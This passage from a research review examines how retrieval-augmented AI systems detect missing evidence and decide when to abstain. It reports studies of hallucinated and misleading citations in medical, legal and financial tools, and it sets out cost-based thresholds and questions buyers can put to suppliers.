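- For open models, they sample 20 answers to each question and prompt the model five times to judge whether an answer is correct. The share of favourable judgements is the confidence, known as P(True).
- For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they ask for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and keep the more probable one.

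A logistic regression then estimates the risk of a wrong answer from the two signals:

risk = σ(b + w₁s + w₂c)

Here s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and c is the confidence. The method learns the weights b, w₁ and w₂ from examples. The system abstains when the risk exceeds a cut-off. It might give an answer with 90% confidence even if the context is insufficient, but give one with 50% confidence only if the context is sufficient. A developer can change the cut-off without retraining the model.

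Adding the sufficiency signal to confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and question set. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Google's Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it was surest about. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, Gemma gained nothing, and the sufficiency signal's weight in the regression was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so low confidence already identified most of the errors.

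### Detecting evidence gaps cheaply

A large model makes a good rater, but running one for every question adds cost and delay. Chen and colleagues built a smaller scorer, RINSE, which adds together three measurements:

- Coverage: whether some passage matches each short stretch of the question.
- Answer span: whether a small reading model finds a piece of text that it prefers to its "no answer" option.
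- Joint reading: whether the hidden state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, given the question and the five best passages together, resembles its state for sufficient contexts in the training examples.

Each measurement compensates for a weakness in the others. On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, coverage worked well, but the answer-span measurement did little better than chance. This is because news articles may still be full of names and dates that look like answers after someone removes a needed fact.

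Chen and colleagues tested how often RINSE scored a sufficient context higher than an insufficient one, where guessing would be right half the time. RINSE ranked 83.7% of pairs correctly across six question sets. Joren and colleagues' prompt ranked 78.4% correctly with GPT-6 Luna but only 54.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so that method depends on a strong rater. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, with 68.4%, compared with 79.9% for GPT-6 Luna. On pairs of real search results, RINSE scored 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna scored 80.0%.

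Ranking two contexts for the same question is easier than deciding whether to answer, because the decision requires one cut-off that works for all questions. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE as a gate in front of 12 models, the benefit was modest:

| Average over 12 models | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient contexts answered | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| Sufficient contexts answered | 86.1% | 78.3% |

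On 300 insufficient and 300 sufficient contexts, the gate stopped about 38 unsupported answers per model but blocked about 23 answers to questions that the passages covered. It cut the time spent generating answers by 13.3%. When the score is low, searching again or searching a wider collection could be more useful than abstaining at once.

### Reading the model's internal state before it answers

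The model that will answer the question may contain a usable signal of whether the context is sufficient. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any text. The classifier labels each context as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

The test uses 2,391 questions and replaces the names in their supporting documents with invented ones, so that a model cannot answer from memory. Each question comes with three sets of five documents. One set contains the golden document, one contains only distractors, and one contains two versions of the golden document with different answers.

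Across 16 models, the classifier was right 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For most of the models, prompts that told them to point out missing or conflicting evidence did little better than guessing. The table compares the classifier with the average of four such prompts for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

| True state of the documents | Prompts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 41% correct | 86% correct |
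| Insufficient | 97% correct | 93% correct |
| Conflicting | 44% correct | 90% correct |

The prompts made this model decline far too often, whereas the classifier recognised all three states. But for one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the best prompt matched the classifier at 82%.

A later version of ChatQA scored just 37%, as did an entailment model used without further training. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on examples built the same way as the test. But word patterns alone can't explain its success, because a classifier trained on the words of the same examples reached only 36%. Huq and colleagues also tested their classifiers, without retraining them, on RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples, and report accuracies of 84% to 92% across four model families.

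To use such a classifier, a developer needs access to the model's hidden states and labelled examples from a similar system. Accuracy fell when the prompt put the question before the documents, and as the number of documents grew. Classifiers transferred well between three post-trained versions of OLMo-2-1B but not between those versions and the base model, so it would be safer to retrain the classifier after retrieval fine-tuning. The classifier evaluates only the documents, so a system that allows answers from memory would still have to determine whether the model can answer correctly without them.

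Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, bring memory into the decision. Their internal prober runs the model on the question alone and on the question with its passages, and predicts the quality of each answer from the hidden states. It then estimates the benefit of retrieval:

gain = log(predicted quality with passages / predicted quality without passages)

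The system answers with the passages if the gain is positive and from memory otherwise. For Falcon3-10B with a keyword search, this raised average answer quality, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.477 to 0.501 on Natural Questions. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 0.558. On HotpotQA, quality rose only from 0.525 to 0.530.

This helps with memory-only questions, where the passages can only do harm. It does not identify "neither" questions, because when both answers are bad, their ratio is close to one and the gain is close to zero. A developer could try making the system abstain when both predicted qualities are low, but Dado and colleagues tested only the choice between using the passages and ignoring them.

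### Confidence from repeated answers

Most commercial models don't expose their hidden states, but anyone can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A model that has learned that the Oberoi Group has its head office in Delhi should answer "Delhi" each time, while one that is guessing will probably name different cities.

Zhou and colleagues sample 16 replies and take the most common answer. Two of their confidence measures are:

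- Agreement: the share of replies that give the most common answer.
- Top-two gap: that share minus the share for the second most common answer.

If ten of 16 replies name Delhi, four name Mumbai and two name Jakarta, agreement is 10/16, or 0.625, and the gap between the top two answers is 6/16, or 0.375. The system has to treat "Delhi" and "New Delhi" as the same answer, so it may need a second model to compare meanings.

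Agreement is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.625 gives a squared error of about 0.14 if the answer is right and 0.39 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.5 on every answer always scores 0.25.

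The table gives their results for a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones. Stated confidence is a number the model writes alongside a single answer. The scores exclude replies in which the model abstained.

| Measure | Language | No passages | Ten noise passages | One golden, nine noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Agreement | Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
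| Top-two gap | English | 0.104 | 0.162 | 0.041 |
| Top-two gap | Chinese | 0.201 | 0.182 | 0.083 |
| Stated confidence | English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence | Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

When the ten passages included a golden one, agreement was a good guide to correctness in both languages, and adding ten more distractors hardly changed this. When all the passages were noise, agreement became less reliable. The top-two gap became slightly more reliable on the Chinese questions, and stated confidence, which had been a very poor guide, improved in both languages.

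In the Chinese test under noise, only about 17% of Qwen's answers were correct. Assigning every answer a confidence of 17% would therefore have scored about 0.14, which is better than the 0.261 for agreement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models become strongly overconfident when every passage is noise. A likely reason is that a passage can push all the replies towards the same mistake. If the only city in the input is Jakarta, a model may answer "Jakarta" 16 times out of 16.

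### Comparing uncertainty with and without passages

Because noise distorts confidence, Zhou and colleagues also measure the model's uncertainty without any passages. Their rule uses the change:

ΔU = uncertainty with passages − uncertainty without passages

In the first stage, the system uses two thresholds, one on the uncertainty without passages and one on ΔU, to judge whether the answer lies in memory, in the passages or in neither. In the second stage, it applies a third threshold to decide whether to abstain, but only if the first stage found support in neither.

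A system can decide whether to answer by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved passages. In the earlier example, a search for how many grams make a kilogram returned only rules for posting parcels. The model's uncertainty is low without passages, so the system can answer from memory even if the parcel rules raise that uncertainty. For a question about parental leave, the uncertainty is high without passages and falls sharply when the model receives the right handbook page. If it stays high both with and without passages, the system has a reason to abstain.

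Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with a single threshold on the model's confidence when it had ten noise passages. The last two columns give over-abstention as a share of the questions the model should have answered.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, single threshold | Accuracy, two stages | Over-abstention, single threshold | Over-abstention, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
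| Untuned | 0.290 | 0.437 | 0.523 | 77.0% | 28.2% |
| Golden only | 0.400 | 0.683 | 0.697 | 24.3% | 10.6% |
| Noise only | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.729 | 46.2% | 17.6% |

The golden-only version, which was trained never to abstain, improved the most. Most of its improvement came from the single threshold, and the two-stage rule mainly reduced needless refusals. The second measurement made a larger difference to accuracy for the other two versions.

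These results are probably close to the best that the rule can do. Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many values on a development set, a separate set of questions used for tuning, and every test question in this comparison came with only noise. The best thresholds may be different in a real system, where many searches succeed, and a misleading passage can lower a model's uncertainty just as a golden one does. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 32 replies to each question, 16 with passages and 16 without.

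### Confidence checks on models that always answer

Sun and colleagues tried three confidence checks on the fine-tuned models RAAT, Ret-Robust and ChatQA, using passages from an ordinary search. The checks were self-assessment with P(True), the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and agreement among repeated answers.

| Model and check | Accuracy | Correct inside the boundary | Abstention on "neither" questions | Abstention precision |
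|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT | 46.2% | 70.2% | 0% | None to score |
| + self-assessment | 45.0% | 65.0% | 6.7% | 32.1% |
| + token probabilities | 49.2% | 58.8% | 30.9% | 45.1% |
| + agreement | 51.4% | 69.0% | 16.3% | 58.4% |
| Ret-Robust | 51.6% | 71.0% | 0% | None to score |
| + self-assessment | 50.9% | 56.0% | 37.5% | 33.6% |
| + token probabilities | 53.6% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 52.9% |
| + agreement | 53.9% | 71.8% | 6.3% | 52.5% |
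| ChatQA | 46.1% | 60.9% | 10.2% | 71.8% |
| + self-assessment | 50.1% | 45.2% | 61.9% | 42.6% |
| + token probabilities | 46.6% | 57.8% | 19.3% | 44.9% |
| + agreement | 46.5% | 61.0% | 11.3% | 44.0% |

No check raised accuracy by more than about five points, whereas retraining with Divide-Then-Align raised it by 13 to 19. On RAAT, self-assessment was slightly worse than random abstention. Its precision was 32.1%, while abstaining at random would have given about 34%, the share of "neither" questions in the test. On ChatQA, self-assessment caught 61.9% of the "neither" questions, but correct answers inside the boundary fell by almost 16 points.

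Agreement did the least damage. On RAAT, it led to roughly 120 needless abstentions but only about 24 fewer correct answers, because RAAT had already been getting most of those questions wrong. The system still gave about 1,350 wrong answers to 3,000 questions, down from 1,614.

Further training on answers can weaken a check based on token probabilities. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned RAAT again on questions paired with their correct answers, the check caught only 10.8% of the "neither" questions, down from 30.9%. The training may have made the model more confident in all its answers, but Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

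The training targets for Zhou and colleagues' golden-only model were all answers, but a single confidence threshold still raised its accuracy by 28 points. Their test favoured a threshold more than the test of RAAT did, because every context was noise and about half the questions called for abstention, compared with about a third in the RAAT test. The two tests also used different models, questions and confidence measures. A developer therefore can't assume that answer-only training has either ruined a model's confidence or left it intact.

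### Checking the finished answer against the passages

An entailment check can test whether the passages support the model's answer. The check joins the question and answer into a statement, such as "The Oberoi Group has its head office in Mumbai", and a separate model estimates the probability that the passages imply it. If the only passage describes a hotel in Jakarta, the probability should be low. The system can then withhold the answer, search again or tell the user that the documents don't support the answer. A long answer may mix supported and unsupported statements, so each statement needs its own check. A plain text search takes less compute for checking quotations.

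An entailment check suits a system that must answer only from its passages. If the system may also answer from memory, the check rejects good answers. "Delhi" fails just as "Mumbai" does, because the Jakarta passage supports neither. The check also doesn't test whether a passage is true, so it accepts an answer copied from a false one.

Entailment models also make mistakes about what a text implies. TRUE-NLI missed more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts in Joren and colleagues' test, even though it was given the correct answers to check.

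Chen and colleagues tested four checks on generated answers: entailment, self-assessment, variation in meaning among repeated answers, and token probabilities. Given pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts, they measured how often each check scored the sufficient one higher. Entailment did so for 92.9% of pairs built from recent Wikipedia articles, but for only 51.7% on NeoQA. All four checks scored between 50.3% and 52.0% on NeoQA, barely better than guessing.

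The news events in NeoQA are invented, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training, but its confidence remained high for answers it drew from the remaining articles. Those articles contained plausible answers, which may also have caused errors in the entailment check. The tests used an answering model with only 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well contexts were ranked, not the share of wrong answers caught. They don't show how well a strong entailment model would check a strong model's answers.

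Dado and colleagues compared entailment with uncertainty as ways to predict how much retrieval would improve an answer. They measured each as the difference between the answer with passages and the answer without. Across 36 combinations of model, search method, question set and quality measure, uncertainty correlated more strongly with the improvement in 20 and entailment in 16. They suggest that entailment is an uneven predictor because it doesn't account for what the model knows.

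### Choosing a check

The table compares the checks by what they require and how much delay they add. The times are medians from Chen and colleagues' tests on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Check | Access needed | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating by a large model | Question and passages | One more call to a large model |
| RINSE | Question and passages | 36.5 milliseconds, though the slowest 5% of questions took over 600 |
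| Classifier on hidden states | The model's internals and labelled examples | Almost nothing after the model has read the prompt |
| Agreement with and without passages | Repeated answers | Up to 32 replies per question |
| Entailment | Passages and finished answer | 142 milliseconds with a very small answering model |

If the system must answer only from its documents, a sufficiency check before generation is the natural first step, since it avoids generating answers that the system would have to withhold. An entailment check can then test the answer itself, because a model may misread sufficient passages or add something of its own. Both checks can run on separate models, so they work even if the answering model is available only through an API.

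A system that is allowed to answer from the model's memory needs some measure of what the model knows. Selective generation is the easiest method to add to a commercial model, since it needs only a sufficiency rating and the model's estimate of its own confidence. The two-stage rule gives more information but suits low volumes of questions, where a wait of several seconds and a higher bill are acceptable. A classifier on the model's hidden states is the better choice for an open model with a tight limit on delay, if the developer can collect training examples from the system's own searches. Dado and colleagues' prober cuts the computation for producing tokens by 82% to 95% because it avoids generating two complete answers.

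Adding checks also causes more needless abstentions. If two checks each block 10% of the answerable questions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will block 19%. The developer should therefore set the thresholds with all the checks running, on questions with the same mix of successful and failed searches that users will produce.

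## Deciding when to answer in medicine, law and finance

How cautious a system should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on what happens when it declines to answer. In medicine, law and finance, an error can injure a patient, lose a case or lead to a bad investment. Systems in these fields often show their sources beside the answer, which can make an unsupported answer look well founded.

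### From a failed search to a confident reply

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an assistant how far to reduce the dose of a newly approved drug for a patient with severe kidney disease. The hospital's collection doesn't yet include the drug's full label, so no document in it contains the answer. The search still returns its closest matches: the standard adult dose, an instruction to halve the dose in liver disease, and the kidney dosing for an older drug of the same type. The model's training ended before the drug was approved, so it can't answer from memory either. This is a "neither" question, and the model should abstain.

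Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a drug to give a patient with severe kidney disease. A model that always answers might reply "Halve the dose" and cite a passage about liver disease. The passage names the right drug, comes from a genuine hospital document and contains the same instruction. The doctor doesn't know the correct dose, so they will catch the mistake only if they open the passage and notice that it concerns the liver. If the full label advises against using the drug at all in severe kidney disease, the patient gets a drug they should never have received.

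### Medical questions with missing evidence

The example is invented, but failed searches and misplaced citations are both common in medical RAG. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half modelled on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B received 16 passages retrieved from medical literature, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia.

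For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages supported even part of an essential statement in the reference answer. The rate was 25% for patients' questions and 37% for exam-style questions, whose long case histories make relevant passages harder to find.

Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.6 irrelevant and 1.2 relevant. The models also gave references that were not among the retrieved passages, which made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. The researchers searched for these online and could not confirm 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. Many of the unconfirmed references had invented titles or authors. These rates imply that about 29% of all Llama's references were unverifiable, compared with about 1% of GPT-4o's.

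The table shows how often the experts judged a statement correct, depending on what the model cited for it.

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Reference supplied by the model itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o was nearly as accurate when it cited an irrelevant passage as when it cited a relevant one, probably because it already knew most of the facts. A clinician who checked an irrelevant citation would often find no support in it for a statement that was true. Llama's error rate more than doubled when it cited an irrelevant passage, so such a citation was a stronger warning that the answer might be wrong.

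A small error rate per statement still affects many answers, because each answer contains many statements. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it, and Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error, so Llama's smaller drop means little.

Kim and colleagues then tried removing irrelevant passages and searching again with the model's first answer as the query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by up to 9 points over its accuracy without retrieval. GPT-4o didn't improve on the same test, because it already answered about 92% correctly without passages. The researchers didn't fine-tune either answering model on retrieved passages, and they measured errors and omissions rather than abstention. Their results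 show how unsupported citations reach a clinician but don't identify the cause.

RAAT is a clearer case, because its retrieval fine-tuning is documented. Sun and colleagues tested it on the biomedical questions of PubMedQA, where it abstained on none of the "neither" questions. After they retrained it with Divide-Then-Align, it abstained on 52.1% of them, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 72.6% to 59.1%. Their percentages convert to these approximate counts per 1,000 questions, of which about 355 were "neither" questions:

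| Outcome | Untuned Llama-2-7B | RAAT | After Divide-Then-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 507 | 468 | 381 |
| Wrong answers | 493 | 532 | 297 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 | 322 |

As on the general questions, the untuned model never abstained. But retrieval fine-tuning can make a model worse in a new field, since RAAT gave fewer correct answers in this test than the model it started from. Retraining cut the wrong answers by 44% but led to 137 needless abstentions. A check based on token probabilities, which takes less compute, did worse on both measures. It caught only 25.0% of the "neither" questions, and RAAT then correctly answered just 56.2% of the answerable ones.

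Training a medical model to use its evidence makes it lose more accuracy when a search fails. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares two models trained with reinforcement learning to retrieve evidence. One was rewarded only for the outcome, while the training of the other, MedAgent-R1, also considered whether it used evidence faithfully. With normal evidence, the outcome-only model was 74.56% accurate and MedAgent-R1 was 75.12% accurate. With evidence taken from other questions, the outcome-only model fell to 69.38% and MedAgent-R1 to 58.50%.

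The outcome-only model answered mostly from memory, so the evidence it retrieved had little effect on its answers. MedAgent-R1 depended on its evidence, which gives a clinician more reason to check the sources but also makes abstention more important when the search fails. Its accuracy fell further, to 54.63%, when it received no evidence. Most of the loss therefore came from the absence of useful evidence rather than from irrelevant text misleading the model. These scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how often either model abstained.

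### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that search cases and statutes and write an answer with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't choose them to suit the results. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it declined the question or gave correct information without citing a source.

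| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers most often, partly because it searches only articles written by its owner's staff lawyers. Yet it hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI, which gave three times as many accurate answers. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 46% of Practical Law's were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. Declining often is therefore poor evidence that a tool declines the right questions.

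One exchange with Lexis+ AI shows the "neither" case. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named *Luther v. Locke* and gave a working citation. The case is real, but another judge decided it. The search had probably matched "Luther" to the plaintiff's name. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This was true in a narrow sense, because the link led to a real document.

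Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected false premises in questions, and accuracy was higher on these questions than on ordinary legal research.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Practical Law and 20% of those from Westlaw. That works out to between 6% and 8% of all questions for each product, a rough upper limit on the errors that abstaining after a failed search could have prevented. Westlaw's most common problem was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, often when the retrieved material looked relevant. In one answer, it attributed a promise about users' intellectual property to the court, when the cited opinion attributed it to the defendant.

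The suppliers disclose too little about their models to establish whether retrieval fine-tuning contributed to the errors. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so their error rates don't show how often lawyers encounter errors in everyday use. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after they finished testing the old one.

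A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 US legal research questions to a group of lawyers and four other products: Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. All four products scored above the lawyers and within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The test didn't evaluate Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so the results don't show whether either has improved. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major supplier took part but didn't want its results made public.

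Suppliers can present answering as a strength. In a Business Wire press release, Alexi advertised a 99% response rate and 80% accuracy, compared with 71% accuracy for the lawyers. If both of Alexi's figures cover the same questions, it gave answers containing some error to about a fifth of them. Alexi also presented ChatGPT's higher non-response rate as a weakness, without reporting whether ChatGPT was right to decline.

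### Incidents and professional guidance

In the best-known legal incident, a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Reporters have since documented many similar filings. The error in Lexis+ AI's answer about Judge Wilgarten would be harder to catch, because the case it cited exists and a lawyer who checked only that would miss the error.

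Courts and professional bodies responded by placing duties on lawyers. By May 2024, according to Magesh and colleagues, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Bar associations in California, New York and Florida had published guidance. The New York association's AI task force wrote that lawyers "have a duty to understand the benefits, risks and ethical implications" of their tools. The profession's general rules also require lawyers to be competent and to supervise non-lawyers who assist them.

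These duties concern what a lawyer does with an answer, so the supplier still decides when the tool should decline. Magesh and colleagues object that lawyers can't assess a tool's risks without specific error rates, which no legal AI company had published at the time. Checking every citation partly makes up for the missing rates, but it takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and each claim in them needed its own check. Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so its least reliable claims were the hardest to verify.

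*Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) proposes that medical systems abstain by default, unless the retrieved evidence is specific enough and the question resembles those the system was built for. Its method scores each question and passes only low-scoring ones to the model. For the rest, the system can search more widely or refer the question to a human expert.

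### Financial questions and the wrong document

An analyst may ask about a company's annual report after attaching the wrong file, or after an upload has failed without warning. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailSafeQA, which tests these situations with 220 examples based on the annual reports of US companies. One condition pairs each question with an unrelated report, and another leaves the document out.

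Under the strict rule, the model was supposed to point out the problem without using general knowledge. A second model graded each reply from 1 to 6, and a grade of 4 or more counted as a pass. The table shows the pass rates for seven of the 24 models tested.

| Model | Right document | Wrong document | No document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98% | 67% | 51% |
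| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 51% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 89% | 68% |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 96% | 95% | 66% |

The models performed similarly when given the right document. Without it, o3-mini failed in 41% of cases, averaged across the two conditions, and other reasoning models failed in up to 70%. Kamble and colleagues describe these failures as fabricated information. Larger models were not always safer, as the two Llama models show.

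The models were also much more likely to invent material when asked for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. About a sixth of the examples were writing tasks. Without a usable document, GPT-4o's average pass rate was 50% on questions and 25% on writing tasks. The researchers suggest asking a question first to get the facts and then using them in the text, but they didn't test this.

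These models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers tested them as released, without fine-tuning them on retrieved passages. The results therefore show that the problem exists in finance, but not that retrieval fine-tuning causes it. Palmyra-Fin, which had the best overall score, was developed by Writer, which also ran the study.

The test may also make the wrong document too easy to spot, because the researchers matched questions and reports at random. In practice, an analyst is more likely to attach the right company's report for the wrong year. That report would contain a revenue figure in the expected place, which the model could copy. Ordinary software can detect a failed upload before the question reaches the model, but it can't detect that a readable document is the wrong one.

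### Setting the threshold from the cost of an error

The threshold used for training rewards also applies to a finished system, which should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. If a hospital decides that one wrong dose does as much harm as 99 correct answers do good, the system should answer a dosing question only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. If someone asks which meeting room has a projector, a wrong answer causes only a short walk, so c might be 0.1 and the system should answer when its chance of being right is above about 9%.

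A 99% threshold is hard to verify. If a supplier tests 50 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. The supplier would need about 300 answers without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

The value of c depends on whether someone catches the error before acting on it. Suppose an undetected mistake in a legal brief does as much harm as 20 correct answers do good. If nobody checks the tool's answers, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If the lawyer catches four errors in five, the average harm per error falls to 4 and the threshold to 80%, before counting the time spent checking. Misleading citations make errors harder to catch, so they raise the threshold the system should use.

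The same reasoning applies to a whole product. Lexis+ AI gave about 3.8 accurate answers for every hallucinated one on the questions from Magesh and colleagues. If incomplete answers do no harm, the tool helps overall on such questions as long as the harm from one hallucinated answer is less than the benefit of 3.8 accurate ones. That may be true for a lawyer who checks the sources, but it probably isn't for one who files the answer unread.

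### When abstaining also does harm

Declining a question can be costly too. A doctor treating a poisoned patient at night may have nobody else to ask. If each abstention costs d, answering is better when:

p − c(1 − p) > −d, which gives p > (c − d)/(1 + c)

If the harm from a wrong answer is c = 99 and the harm from abstaining is d = 0, the threshold for answering is 99%. If abstaining does about half as much harm as a wrong answer (d = 50), the threshold drops to 49%. If abstaining does at least as much harm as a wrong answer, answering is better than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

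A good handover has the opposite effect. If the system passes the question to a pharmacist who usually answers within minutes, abstaining has value in itself, so d is negative. With c = 9 and d = −0.5, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. A hospital can therefore run a more cautious system if it improves what happens after an abstention. In the kidney example, the assistant could reply that it found no kidney dosing for this drug, list the documents it searched and offer to contact the pharmacist.

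These costs also determine whether retraining a model is worthwhile. The earlier break-even for repairing RAAT with Divide-Then-Align, an error cost of about 0.14 (129 correct answers lost for 952 wrong ones avoided), assumed that abstaining costs nothing. But the repaired model abstained about 1,081 times on those 3,000 general questions, so with a cost for each abstention the condition becomes:

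952c > 129 + 1,081d, or c > 0.14 + 1.14d

For every 1,000 PubMedQA questions, the repair led to about 322 abstentions, 87 fewer correct answers and 235 fewer wrong ones. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention −d, the repair raises the total score when c > 0.37 + 1.37d.

| Cost of an abstention (d) | Repair pays on general questions if c exceeds | Repair pays on PubMedQA if c exceeds |
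|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 7.22 |

For a routine question, the user can look up the answer elsewhere, so the harm of an abstention, d, is small and the repair is worthwhile even if an error is only a little worse than a nuisance. For an urgent question, d is larger and the repair may not be worthwhile. For example, if the harm of an abstention is 5 and that of an error is 6, the repair is worthwhile on the general questions but not on the biomedical ones.

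Even when the repair is worthwhile, the repaired model may not be good enough to use. On PubMedQA, it gave 381 correct answers for every 297 wrong ones. If abstaining does no harm, declining every question is better than using this model when an error does more harm than about 1.28 correct answers (381/297) do good. The untuned Llama-2-7B is the better choice when an error does less harm than about 0.64 correct answers do good. The repaired model is therefore the best option only between those two values, and a clinical error will usually do far more harm than that. A stronger model should be useful over a wider range, but its supplier would need to show this with the same counts.

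The formulas use a single c and a single d, but a real system gets questions with very different stakes. A check outside the model can apply a stricter cut-off to questions about doses than to questions about visiting hours. This is harder to do by retraining, because the training data set one balance between answering and abstaining for every kind of question.

### What to ask a supplier

A buyer needs evidence from the product as sold, on questions and documents like their own. These questions ask for it:

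1. Did anyone train the model on retrieved passages, and did any of the training targets abstain? If every target was an answer, the buyer should expect the model to answer when the search fails, whatever its instructions tell it to do.
2. May the product answer from the model's memory? If it may, the supplier should show how users can tell those answers from ones based on documents.
3. How many answers were correct, wrong and declined, counted separately for answerable and unanswerable questions? A response rate or an accuracy figure alone isn't enough to work out the costs.
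4. What happens when the evidence is missing, and what happens when it is misleading? The supplier should report the two separately, because a model can pass the first test and fail the second, as the small models tested by Setiawan did. Having them reason step by step first helped little.
5. What does the supplier count as a hallucination? A product can link only to real documents and still misstate what they contain, so the supplier should report how often each citation supports the sentence it accompanies.
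6. May the buyer run their own tests and publish the results? Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool from Magesh and colleagues, and granted it only after they had released their first results.
7. Will the supplier repeat the tests when it changes the model or the search system? Magesh and colleagues noticed the products' answers changing even during their study.
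8. Can the buyer set a different threshold for each type of question, and who receives the questions that the system declines? The supplier should also state how long that person usually takes to reply, since the delay is a large part of what an abstention costs.
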